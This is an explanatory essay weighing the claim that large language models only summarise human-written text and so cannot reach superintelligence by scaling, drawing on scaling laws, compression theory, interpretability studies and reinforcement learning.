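# Is summarising information only a small part of human cognition, and does that rule out superintelligence by scaling?

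## What does the argument claim?

A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and then, usually, trained further to make it useful. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers have improved them largely by scaling, which means building bigger networks and training them on more text with more computing power. Some researchers and commentators expect further scaling to produce superintelligence, a machine intellect far above the human level. Critics reply that a language model condenses and rearranges what people have already written, while human thinking also involves finding new problems, acting on the world, testing ideas against the results and choosing new goals. They argue that scaling makes a model better at condensing and rearranging text but brings it no closer to these other abilities.

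One influential statement comes from a political scientist, a psychologist, a statistician and a sociologist. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, class language models with writing, print and markets, as tools through which people use what other people know. Set out step by step, the argument has four premises:

1. Language models summarise information that people have generated.
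2. Human cognition also includes posing problems, acting on the world, testing ideas and setting goals.
3. Scaling improves the summarising without supplying the rest.
4. Superintelligence needs the rest.

Therefore scaling will not produce superintelligence.

The argument uses "summarise" in a broad sense. Farrell and colleagues say that language models also reorganise what they condense, for instance by turning a plain argument into flowery metaphor. They compare the result to a market price, which compresses many facts about supply and demand into one usable number and loses most of the detail. So a new sonnet about tax law can still count as a summary if it only rearranges what people had already put into words.

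The conclusion follows from premises 3 and 4 alone. Premises 1 and 2 are meant to make premise 3 believable. It matters little whether summarising makes up a twentieth of human cognition or half of it, because the argument depends on whether superintelligence requires the missing part, not on how large that part is. Farrell and colleagues object only to the claim that scaling will lead to superintelligence. They see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day do what people do, since human brains manage it.

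### How developers make a language model

Whether premise 3 is true depends on what happens in training, which has several stages.

In pretraining, the first stage, software splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The network receives a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The right answer is always the token that comes next in the existing text. The loss, which is the penalty for a poor prediction, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to that token. It is 0.69 if the probability was one half and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. An algorithm then adjusts the network's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that the right token would have received a slightly higher probability, and the cycle repeats. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues,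 2022) describes one such run at DeepMind. The model, Chinchilla, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 45 per cent of them from a collection of web pages and 30 per cent from books.

A pretrained network continues text, which doesn't always answer a question well. Developers therefore also train it with reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out answers and an algorithm shifts it towards those that earn reward. In the older form, the reward comes from human ratings. Farrell and colleagues put the number of raters in the tens of thousands. Usually a second network learns to imitate the raters, so developers can train the main network on far more answers than people could read.

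A newer form uses tasks with checkable answers, such as a mathematical problem with a known result or a program that must pass a set of tests. The model writes many attempts, often with long intermediate reasoning. A computer checks each attempt, and the algorithm makes the reasoning in the successful ones more probable. People still choose the tasks and write the checker, but they don't have to write the solutions.

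Finally, developers set the model up as an agent. A surrounding program carries out the commands that the model writes, such as running code or opening a file, then returns the result as new text and prompts it for the next step. The model's parameters can stay fixed throughout, but its input now includes information that was in no training text, such as the error message that this particular program produced a second ago.

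Premise 1 describes pretraining well. It also fits training on human ratings fairly well, because the reward is still a condensed record of human judgement. It fits the later stages of training less well. Farrell and colleagues correctly observe that even the newest "chain of thought" models, which write out intermediate reasoning, regularly start from dialogue with their human users. But that concerns where the problem comes from. A critic who also wants to call the solution a summary needs a further argument, for example that the successful attempts only recombine steps already present in human text.

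### What a scaling law predicts

The confidence of those who favour scaling rests partly on a regularity in pretraining. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to many training runs, that gives the loss a model will reach from its size, its data or its computing power. Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). In one version of their law, loss falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.052, so that ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11 per cent. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and fitted a form that separates the causes:

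$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

L is the average loss per token at the end of pretraining. N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. E is the loss that a perfect predictor would still have, because there is often more than one reasonable next word. The second term is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. A, B, a and b are constants that the researchers estimate from the runs.

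They reported E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the data points from a published graph and found that these values fit the data badly. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had made the fit worse. Their corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The correction left the formula itself unchanged, and it is still widely used. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) discusses the continuing difficulty of estimating its constants.

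With the corrected constants, a model of Chinchilla's size and data should reach a loss of about 1.97, roughly the uncertainty of an even choice among seven tokens. Using ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which takes about a hundred times the computing power, lowers the loss to 1.89. Another hundredfold increase in computing power lowers it by less, to 1.85. The predicted loss never falls below 1.82, which is close to an even choice among six tokens.

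The floor, E, measures how unpredictable the text is and is not a limit on intelligence. A model that reached it would predict human text as well as anything can, but the equation has no term for what the model could do with its knowledge. The estimate of E is also uncertain. The correction moved it by 0.12, which is more than the whole gain from the first hundredfold increase in computing power.

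The formula doesn't predict abilities either. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39 per cent) improved smoothly and predictably as pretraining loss fell. On the others it jumped suddenly, got worse, rose and fell again, or followed no clear trend. Sudden jumps are hard to forecast because, as *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes, models can perform alike on a task at every small size and differ only at a larger one. The 39 per cent comes from one set of experiments, though, and Lourie and colleagues allow that more tasks may prove predictable with better methods of measurement.

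Loss is still informative about capabilities. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) relies on an earlier finding that models with the same pretraining data and the same loss end up with the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have named beforehand. A lower loss therefore goes with changes in what a model can do, but the loss curve does not show which changes. Extending the curve cannot predict superintelligence, which is not a value of the loss, and a flattening curve does not prove that models will never pose problems or experiment.

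### Two senses of scaling

"Scaling" in the narrow sense means increasing only the data, parameters and computing power used in pretraining. In the broad sense it means more of everything developers now use, including reinforcement learning, longer reasoning, tools and agents. The formula above covers only the narrow sense. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points out that training after pretraining can substantially change a model's performance on tasks, even when the computing power used for pretraining stays the same.

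Critics mostly define scaling narrowly. Farrell and colleagues describe it as "simply taking the current designs" and increasing data and computing power. In a 2025 essay for The Verge, Benjamin Riley mocks the belief that large amounts of data and increasingly powerful chips will produce general intelligence by improving "our statistical correlations". beSpacific's *Large language mistake* reproduces part of the essay.

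Premise 3 can be true of narrow scaling but false of broad scaling. The testing of ideas is an example. In pretraining, a network reads about experiments but never performs one. Another trillion tokens would add more reports of other people's experiments, but the network still wouldn't choose what to try next. If the same network can run programs on a computer, it can write one, run it, see it fail, change one line and run it again. That is an intervention, an action on a system in order to learn from what happens, even if the system is modest. If developers then reward the model for repairs that work, more training of this kind exercises the ability that is missing according to premise 3. This may not be enough, and experiments would have to show whether more of it closes the gap. But the model no longer only reads, which was the reason for thinking that pretraining could never supply the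 ability.

A critic can respond in two ways. The first is to say that tools and rewards are additions to the model and don't count as scaling. This saves the premise but confines the argument to pretraining, so it has little bearing on the systems developers are building, which already use those additions. The second is to accept the broad sense of scaling and examine the missing abilities one at a time. An agent that repairs programs acts and tests, but a person usually chose the program and decided what counts as repaired. Even if scaling produces agents that can test, they might still be unable to pose problems or set goals. I think the second response is much stronger, but it turns premise 3 into several claims, each of which needs its own evidence.

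### What would count as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* draws the usual distinction that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly human-level and responds flexibly across a wide range of domains, while superintelligence has to surpass people in practically all of them. *Isn’t ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, uses a stricter definition. It reserves the word for a system that no person or group of people could compete with in any practically important domain, and separates that from AI that is merely smarter than the most competent humans.

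Critics often target AGI and superintelligence together, but they are different. A system that fell short of people across a broad range of domains would be neither. A system that far outperformed people at mathematics, programming and persuasion but could not run a laboratory would be harder to classify, because Bostrom defines superintelligence as greatly exceeding people in "virtually all" domains and doesn't specify how many exceptions that allows.

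There is also a gap between Bostrom's definition, which concerns what an intellect achieves, and premise 2, which lists ways in which people achieve things. Premise 4 has to connect them by showing, for example, that nothing could outperform scientists at science without posing problems and running tests of its own. That is plausible for science, but less obvious for a domain where the problems are already posed.

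### Three conclusions of different strength

Critics who share the premises draw different conclusions from them. The strongest is that scaling cannot reach superintelligence. Farrell and colleagues come close to it when they call large models fundamentally different from intelligent agents and add that scaling "won't change this". The computer scientist Cal Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, is as firm that scaling "won't be nearly enough", and he doubts that superintelligence is possible at all. He also dismisses the hope that language models will program far better versions of themselves, saying that its supporters avoid the technical details. That is a fair complaint about missing evidence, but it does not show that such self-improvement is impossible.

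To rule out superintelligence by scaling, a critic must show that no amount of scaling supplies the missing abilities (premise 3) and that no superintelligence could do without them (premise 4). If one ability that critics called unreachable later appears with scale, that weakens the general case for premise 3, even if others stay missing.

Riley's conclusion is milder. Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'* quotes him as saying "we have little reason to believe" that ever more sophisticated modelling of language will create an intelligence that matches or surpasses ours. Taken literally, this reports a lack of evidence for success, which is weaker than evidence of failure. Most readers will take it to mean that scaling is unlikely to produce such an intelligence, and premises that are only probable can support that claim. The support weakens as doubts about the premises add up. Someone who gives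 premise 3 a probability of 0.8, and premise 4 the same probability if premise 3 holds, should give the two together only 0.64. The other 0.36 is the chance that this argument fails, not the chance that scaling succeeds, because scaling could still fall short for some other reason, such as cost.

The mildest conclusion is that scaling is not the best route. Some cognitive scientists would keep language models as the language component of a larger system and build the rest on theories of how people think before they have words. They expect such a system to be more robust and to need less data and power. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* gives some support to looking beyond scaling. It argues that the uneven abilities of today's systems arguably come from intrinsic limitations of language models. But even if scaling is the worse method, it could still reach superintelligence, later or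 at greater expense. The conclusion therefore does little to reduce concern about catastrophic risk, because companies that have already invested in scaling may continue until it succeeds.

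## Why call a language model a summary of what people wrote?

Premise 1 rests on a comparison with markets and government offices. Farrell and colleagues take the idea that a price is a summary from the economist Friedrich Hayek. A baker who sees flour become more expensive can use less of it without knowing whether the cause was a drought or a new biscuit factory. They also draw on the anthropologist James Scott, who argued that states manage large populations by sorting them into categories. An official who works with the categories can ignore almost everything else about the people in them. Both kinds of summary are "lossy", meaning that they are incomplete and selective, and that the original information can't be recovered from them.

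A summary can leave out important information. Before the financial crisis of 2008, central banks watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building. Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, add a case from nineteenth-century Chicago. Merchants sorted grain into a few broad grades so that buyers no longer had to inspect every load. The owners of the grain elevators, which stored the crop, could then mix good grain with poorer grain until the blend just qualified for a higher-priced grade. Farmers felt robbed but struggled to explain how such a technical-looking system cheated them.

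On this view, a language model summarises text as a price summarises information about flour. Shalizi, the statistician among the four, describes the mechanism in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (2025). A prompt narrows the probability distribution the model learned in pretraining, and the reply is a sample of what would be likely to follow the prompt. Since most prompts never occurred in the training text, the model has to treat differently worded passages as similar and pool what came after them, which statisticians call smoothing. Smoothing lets the model respond sensibly to new questions, but it loses information because it ignores differences between the passages it treats as alike.

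A person who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants, even though the exchange seems to involve only a machine. Farrell and Shalizi point out that anyone with access to the model and its training text can trace an output back to individual source documents. Gopnik makes the same point with a folk tale. The Templeton Foundation reports that she rejects the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and escapes control, and prefers the story of stone soup, in which travellers promise soup from a stone and the villagers bring everything that gives it flavour. In this comparison, the stone stands for the algorithms and the villagers for the people who wrote the text, rated the answers and thought up the prompts.

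The word "lossy" recalls Ted Chiang's 2023 New Yorker essay, *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*. The JPEG format saves space by discarding fine detail from a photograph, so the reopened picture looks right at a glance but differs from the original. The comparison suits a model's memory for facts, which is often good on the gist and unreliable on the details. It suits the model's other uses less well, because opening a JPEG only rebuilds the stored photograph and can't show how the same scene would look in the rain.

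Farrell and colleagues allow for those other uses. They say that library catalogues, search engines and Wikipedia summarise information, but that large models "do not merely summarize". Models also reorganise it, as markets and bureaucracies do. They hope that models will find patterns in human culture that no individual has noticed, and that several models with different perspectives could debate one another and locate gaps in human expertise. "Mere summariser" is therefore a poor description of their view. Their comparison with markets already allows for novelty, because a price reflects what traders know and want, yet no trader knew the price before trading began. A model producing an idea that nobody wrote down would not, by itself, refute them. But if a summary can contain new ideas, calling a model a summary sets no obvious limit on what it can reveal.

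### What people have that a library lacks

The limit has to come from the other half of Farrell and colleagues' argument, which lists what people can do. Humans and other animals perceive a changing world and act on it, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence comes in, and design new goals. Cultural technologies depend on these abilities. Print can spread a discovery only if somebody makes one, or as they put it, "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation."

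The paper then claims, with little support, that scaling will not change what large models are. Its example is hallucination, the tendency of models to state falsehoods fluently. It attributes this to models having no conception of truth and falsity, while granting that practical steps can reduce it. Mostly it relies on the classification itself. A reader who commented on Farrell's announcement of the paper complained that it picks out some past technologies, asserts that large models resemble them and offers no evidence. That is too harsh on the comparison with prices, which identifies a shared mechanism, but it is a fair complaint about scaling. Shalizi says that worrying about models growing into uncontrollable intelligences makes about as much sense as nightmares about card catalogues going feral. But training changes how a neural network works, which adding cards to a catalogue doesn't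 do, and whether enough training produces new abilities is the point in dispute.

Farrell and colleagues concede that an artificial system could in principle have the human abilities, which narrows their conclusion further. They note that some systems, in robotics for example, already attempt something like truth-finding, though in 2025 they judged these very far from what people can do. Their claim is therefore about large models built from human text, images and video. It leaves open what other designs could do, and it doesn't settle what to call a combination of the two. For example, an engineer who has a language model control a laboratory robot, and rewards it for experiments that work, has done more than make the model larger.

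### Passing on information and finding things out

Gopnik made the category argument well before the Science paper. In *Imitation and Innovation in AI* (2023), she said that intelligence and agency were the wrong categories for understanding early language models such as GPT-3. Her claim rests on a distinction between transmission, which means passing on what others know, and truth-seeking, which means finding out how the world is.

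Alison Gopnik explained this view to the economist Tyler Cowen in an October 2025 interview, *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (Conversations with Tyler). She asked him whether he or the Berkeley library knew more. The library holds far more information, but nobody mistakes it for a scholar, or the legal code for a lawyer. She also thinks babies learn in order to find out what is true, whereas developers train models to produce whatever people will like. She suggested that this is why models that write out their reasoning still hallucinate. Cowen replied that hallucination rates were falling fast.

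Gopnik's diagnosis fits training on human ratings but not training on checkable answers, where a correct proof earns the reward whether or not anyone likes it. A defender could still say that satisfying a checker on problems someone else has chosen falls well short of investigating the world. In the abstract of her lecture *Transmission Versus Truth* (Santa Fe Institute, 2025), Gopnik credits "intrinsically motivated" reinforcement learning, in which the reward comes from something like learning itself, with helping exploration and truth-finding. She classes language models as means of cultural transmission. But developers now use reinforcement learning on language models, mostly with rewards from outside, so her two classes of system have begun to overlap.

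In the same lecture, Gopnik denies that general intelligence exists. She divides intelligence into three kinds, which are defined briefly in Wonderfest's *Three Intelligences*. Exploitation is the pursuit of goals and resources, and it dominates adult life. Exploration is the search for information about the world, and it dominates childhood. Care, which she also calls empowerment, means helping and teaching others, and it becomes prominent in old age. She told Cowen about her two-year-old son exploring with a spoon and a whole avocado. He banged the avocado, picked it up and turned it over. Many of these experiments got no avocado into his mouth, but they were a good way to learn about spoons.

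She argues that the kinds conflict because whatever helps with one gets in the way of another. She illustrates this with simulated annealing, a method computers use to search for a good solution to a problem. The program begins with large random jumps between very different solutions, then gradually shifts to small improvements. The jumps keep it from getting stuck on a mediocre answer too early, but if they never stopped, it couldn't refine a good one. She compares young children to the jumping stage.

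If she is right, there is no single quantity called intelligence for scaling to increase. That counts against a common picture of superintelligence, but not against Bostrom's definition, which concerns only performance. The conflict also doesn't show that one machine can't have all three, since simulated annealing is a computer program that explores first and refines later.

In a November 2025 lecture, *Alison Gopnik on why AI is no match for a 4-year-old* (Berkeley Talks), Gopnik said that the secret of human intelligence is a system that develops over time while other intelligent agents care for it. Anyone who wanted a machine with the same kind of intelligence as humans would need to build such a system, but a superintelligence might have a different kind. Aeroplanes fly faster than any bird without being raised by parents, though it is debatable whether science resembles flight in this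 respect.

### Have the authors adjusted for reasoning models and agents?

Cowen objected to Gopnik that the Science paper ignores reasoning models, though it does give them one sentence, under the name "chain of thought" models. Gopnik answered that they work the way other models do, because the web contains many worked solutions that share patterns of steps, and the model reproduces those patterns on a new problem, much as a child in a multiplication class applies a formula. This answer gives critics the further argument they need to count a newly found solution as a summary. But it is an empirical claim, and reinforcement learning makes it harder to defend, since nothing in that procedure requires the successful steps to resemble anything a person wrote.

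Cowen then said he had written an economics problem that no one had ever seen, and the model had beaten most human economists at it. Gopnik asked whether it had reached a new insight about economics or only used the existing apparatus. She said she would be impressed by models that designed experiments revealing something nobody around them knew. Cowen suggested that this was already happening in biology, and she went back to talking about arithmetic. Later she conceded more, saying "we don't know. We'll actually see what happens." Her test is useful because we can tell from it what achievement would count against her, which we can't tell from the category alone.

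She had not changed her thesis by mid-2026. The abstract of her talk at the HowTheLightGetsIn festival still describes large models as summarising information that humans generated. In July she published *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (Gopnik, 2026), which adds a "digital child" to the golem and the soup.

In their 2026 essay, Farrell and Shalizi make much the same claim in different terms. They call language models "coarse-grainings", a term from the study of complex systems for a simplified representation that tries to keep the important features of something complicated. They discuss the later stages of training only briefly, saying that developers have "post-processed" the models so that they seem more natural and carry out more complex tasks. They also cite work by Alexander Hägele and colleagues for the claim that models tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning, in ways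 that scaling cannot readily fix. If that holds up, it is a more direct argument against scaling than anything in the Science paper, but it concerns reliability and would apply whether or not the models were cultural technologies. Farrell and Shalizi mention agents mainly when describing other people's plans for automating government.

In a 2025 footnote, Shalizi wrote that training on human feedback aims to some extent at a distribution that differs from that of the training text, and he thought the possibilities were huge. But the further training moves a model's output from what people wrote, the less accurately "summary of what people wrote" describes the model. The 2026 essay does not address this difficulty.

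Farrell and Shalizi's main argument for a lasting limit is that training rewards good performance on average, so a model gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. If one kind of token makes up a millionth of the training text, and the model's loss on it is 5 higher than it could be, the average loss rises by only 0.000005. A network with limited capacity can lower the average more by using that capacity on more common text, and a situation absent from the data doesn't affect the average at all. They therefore expect even something that loosely approximates AGI to remain lossy.

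They are probably right, but this proves less than it seems to. They say themselves that no organism grasps its surroundings in full detail. Macaques' signals of submission amount to a rough shared summary of who would beat whom, which they use to decide whether to fight or give way. If animals that plainly act on the world also rely on lossy summaries, lossiness cannot distinguish a cultural technology from an agent.

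The response to a surprise is a better candidate. Farrell and Shalizi quote Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein's comparison of officials who deal with the public and the algorithms that replace them. An official who meets an odd case uses it to refine her understanding of the policy, while the algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, possibly with misplaced confidence. A language model set up as an agent falls in between. It can respond to an unexpected error message within a task, but if its parameters stay fixed, the network retains nothing from the episode. Developers retrain the largest models only at long intervals because each training run is expensive.

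Another argument in the essay would apply to any intellect, however capable. The Work Projects Administration, a US employment agency of the 1930s and 1940s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving immediate help to the unemployed. Farrell and Shalizi argue that no method of optimisation can settle such a choice, because the aims have no common measure and people disagree about how much each one matters. This is a good reason to doubt that a superintelligence could replace politics, but it isn't a reason to doubt that one could exist.

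### Can a cultural technology also be an agent?

Shalizi defines a cultural technology as one that modifies the process by which ideas pass from person to person. According to the Science paper, agency consists of perceiving, acting, modelling and setting goals. Something can meet both definitions, because the first concerns its effect on communication between people and the second concerns what it can do. Gopnik's own scheme includes a grandmother who teaches a child, and she transmits culture and is certainly an agent. A critic might answer that she isn't a technology. But if "technology" already implies having no goals of one's own, then classifying language models as technology assumes the conclusion that they aren't agents.

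The Science paper is inconsistent about whether large models are agents. It first says that people should not view them "primarily" as agents, which allows a model to be both a summary and an agent. Elsewhere it says that they are fundamentally different from agents, and no more like them than library card catalogues were. Only this stronger claim supports the conclusion about scaling.

The proponents answer that the agency people see in a chatbot belongs to a character. Farrell and colleagues place chatbots in the same tradition as Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit. People find it hard to think about large impersonal systems, so they turn them into agents, as they do with markets and states. Shalizi argues that prompting a model to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent. In his view, the models have no beliefs, desires or intentions,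 and don't even have goals in the way a thermostat does.

This is persuasive for a chatbot that only talks. But when a surrounding program executes what a model writes, the model can act by writing. It can delete a file, for example, which Peter Rabbit cannot. The thermostat comparison also starts to support the other side. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a setting and switches the heating on or off to close the gap. A model that writes a single reply does nothing like this, but it becomes part of such a loop when a program runs a set of tests, returns the failures and prompts it to try again until every test passes. Shalizi could say that the loop belongs to the program and the goal to whoever wrote the tests, but a thermostat's goal also comes from someone else, the owner who chooses the temperature. This is a very modest sort of goal, and pursuing it is far from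 designing new ones, but it is enough to show that the combined system isn't a catalogue.

Shalizi describes how Allen Newell and Herbert Simon tried out the Logic Theorist, a program for proving theorems, in January 1956, before their computer had arrived. They wrote its subroutines and the contents of its memory on index cards and handed them to graduate students, Simon's wife and his three children. Each person carried out the instructions on a card when called upon, and together they proved the theorems. Shalizi uses the episode to show that it can be hard to tell a social organisation from an information-processing system. It also shows that a system can differ in kind from its parts, since the program was not an agent even though every component of it was. Similarly, a person has goals although no single neuron does. Shalizi may be right that a language model only samples text, but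 the system that contains it could still perceive, test and revise.

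## Is summarising what these models learn to do?

Even if a language model only samples text, it has to learn something to sample well, and the word "summary" suggests that it learns a condensed version of its training data. Predicting a text and compressing it are the same task, a result that *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression* (2024) traces to Claude Shannon's information theory of 1948. If a model gives a token probability p, an ideal code can store that token in −log₂ p bits, where a bit is a single 0 or 1, so more likely tokens get shorter codes.

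A language model might give the last three words of "The cat sat on the mat" probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/16, so encoding them takes 2, 1 and 4 bits, or 7 in all. A better model might give them probabilities of 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4, which brings the total to 4 bits. With probability spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, encoding the three words would take about 47 bits.

A method called arithmetic coding comes very close to these lengths. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible next tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the piece that belongs to the actual token, divides that piece in the same way for the following token, and so on. With the better model, the final piece is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4, or 1/16, wide, and naming a number inside it takes about 4 bits. Anyone with the same model can repeat the divisions and recover the exact words from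 that number.

The training loss is this code length in different units, and dividing it by 0.693 converts it to bits. Chinchilla's predicted loss of 1.97 is 2.84 bits per token, so its 1.4 trillion training tokens would take up about 500 gigabytes, compared with about 5,600 as plain text at four bytes a token. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that, strictly, the model's parameters count too, because the text can't be decoded without them. At two bytes each, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters add 140 gigabytes, which brings the total to about a ninth of the plain text's size.

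This compression is lossless, since the code and the model together reproduce the text exactly. The summaries that Farrell and colleagues describe are lossy, and so is the network when it works without the code, as when someone asks it for a fact from memory. So the mathematics shows that a model with a low loss has found regularities in the text, but not that the model is a summary in their sense. It also leaves open what kind of regularities the model has found. For example, someone shortening a table of square numbers could use the fact that no square ends in 2, 3, 7 or 8, or could replace the whole table with the rule n². The rule is much shorter and also gives squares that were never in the table.

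Some of the regularities that language models learn are useful outside language. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) found that language models were competitive with standard compression programs at compressing images and audio, which the models had never been trained on.

### What good prediction can require

Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, gave the best-known version of the reply to premise 1 in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that to predict the next token well, a model has to understand "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". People's words come from their thoughts, feelings and ideas, so a good enough predictor would have to infer them. He thought such a model could then extrapolate, to "a pretty decent degree", what a person much more capable than anyone in the data would do.

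Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, developed the point the following month in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by the primes. Writing a line such as "391, 17, 23" is easy, because the author picks two primes and multiplies them, but a reader who has seen only 391 must factor it to predict the 17. A model that assigns equal probability to all 21 two-digit primes has a loss of 4.4 bits on that number, while a model that can factor has a loss near zero. Similarly, predicting the results section of a scientific paper requires forecasting the outcome of an experiment that the author only had to report.

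This defeats the simple argument that a model trained on human text can't become more capable than the humans who wrote it. A model that matches human ability can still lower its loss by improving further. But a network may never learn everything that would lower its loss. Yudkowsky himself says that language models obviously won't factor large numbers. Commenters on his post objected that the lowest possible loss is a poor guide to what a particular system will achieve. A network may be too small, or training may settle on a shortcut that predicts nearly as well. If the difficult lines are rare, getting them right hardly changes the average loss, which was Farrell and Shalizi's point about rare tokens.

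Good prediction can therefore require a model of whatever produced the text, but training may not produce one. Sutskever has also become more cautious. In a later interview with Patel, he suggested that inadequate generalisation might help explain why models do better in evaluations than in real use.

We also can't infer from the training task that a network can only do word statistics. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares language models with the brain, which on one theory organises itself by constantly predicting the next sensation. If that theory is right, a person working on a proof uses machinery shaped by prediction, but the proof is not a prediction of sensations. Researchers have to examine a network to find out what it has learned.

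### What trained networks turn out to contain

Small networks are the easiest to examine because researchers can choose data whose source they fully understand. In 2023, Kenneth Li and colleagues published a study of a network that had learned to predict moves in the board game Othello from lists of earlier moves, without being shown a board. They used a probe, a second small model trained to extract information from a network's internal activity, to recover which squares held which pieces. When they altered this internal representation of the board, the predicted moves changed accordingly.

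Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a network that had learned to add on a circle of 113 numbers, the way hours are added on a clock. The network turned each number into an angle and combined the angles, and it correctly answered sums that were not in its training data. Both networks had learned to compute something their data never showed directly.

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a network to imitate chess players and found that it could sometimes outperform every player in the data. This depends on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly the program favours the move the model gives the highest probability. Suppose each player finds the best move in some position 40 per cent of the time and otherwise makes one of three mistakes, each 20 per cent of the time. A faithful imitator also finds the best move 40 per cent of the time. At a temperature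 near zero, the program always picks the most common move, so it finds the best one every time.

Although this refutes the claim that an imitator can't beat its teachers, it fits the critics' broader view quite well. The model pools many players' judgements and cancels their individual errors, much as a market price does for traders, but it can't correct a mistake that most of the players share.

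The most direct evidence for the critics comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025). In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, they tested whether a network that learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's laws. Kepler had found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions. Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance, and his laws also applied to much else.

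Researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planetary positions, each from a different solar system, and trained a network with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. On solar systems it had not seen, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means no error. They then trained it a little further to output the gravitational force on each planet, but its force predictions were poor. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should need few examples for this, because the force follows from the masses and the distance between them.

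The researchers also used a program that searches for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. When they applied it to the network's force predictions, it found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one of these laws, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When a comparison model received the masses, velocities and positions directly, the same search recovered the correct law every time.

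Vafa and colleagues also gave networks new tasks that depended on the Othello board, and checked whether each network treated two sequences of moves alike when both led to the same position. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, a network of the type used in language models scored 0.70, about the same as one that had never trained on Othello (0.71). When they trained a network to output the whole board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the legal moves right, so it had recovered enough of the board for the original task. Finding a board inside a network with a probe therefore doesn't show that the network will use it for other tasks.

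Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit result to the design of the experiment. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate's range into 7,000 tokens, so the network had to learn that neighbouring tokens meant neighbouring places, and it learned this imperfectly. Liu and colleagues simplified the task, gave the network continuous coordinates, and added random noise to the inputs in training so that small errors would not build up.

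The network represented the orbit differently depending on how many past positions it was given. With 100 positions, a probe could read off the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only the last two, the probe could read off the force almost perfectly (0.999), but the ellipse less well. This design choice therefore affected whether the network's representation was closer to Kepler's description of orbits, as ellipses, or Newton's, in terms of force.

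This shows that an ordinary network can represent Newton's force when trained only to predict. But people had to restrict the network, and they knew which force to look for. The unrestricted network predicted better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. More training of the same kind would not favour a switch to Newton's force. That supports premise 3 for narrow scaling on narrow data. It is less certain whether this carries over to language models, because human text covers falling apples and tides as well as orbits, and one rule for all of them saves more bits than a separate shortcut for each. Human text also states Newton's law outright, so a language model that applies the law may have learned it from those statements instead of inferring it.

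### When the reward is a correct answer

All these networks learned by predicting their data. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers instead rewards correct answers, whether or not they resemble human text. Suppose that 80 per cent of the people who discuss a certain puzzle online give the same wrong answer. To minimise its loss, a pretrained model should give that answer a probability of 0.8. If reinforcement learning then gives a reward of 1 for the correct answer and 0 for anything else, the model's average reward is at most 0.2 at first, and training moves it towards the correct answer, however few people gave it.

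Human text still influences the model, since its first attempts come from what it learned in pretraining. Some developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In *Ring-Zero*, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026) used such a penalty in the first stage of training a trillion-parameter model, then removed it because it would have restricted further exploration.

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, shows that a system can learn without human examples. It was given only the rules of chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and it learned each game by playing against itself, starting from random moves. A network estimated which moves were promising and who was likely to win. A search program used these estimates to look ahead and choose better moves than the network alone would have suggested. The network then trained on the search's choices and the final results, which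 improved the next round of search. AlphaZero went on to beat the strongest existing programs in all three games, and its play could not count as a summary of human games because its training included none.

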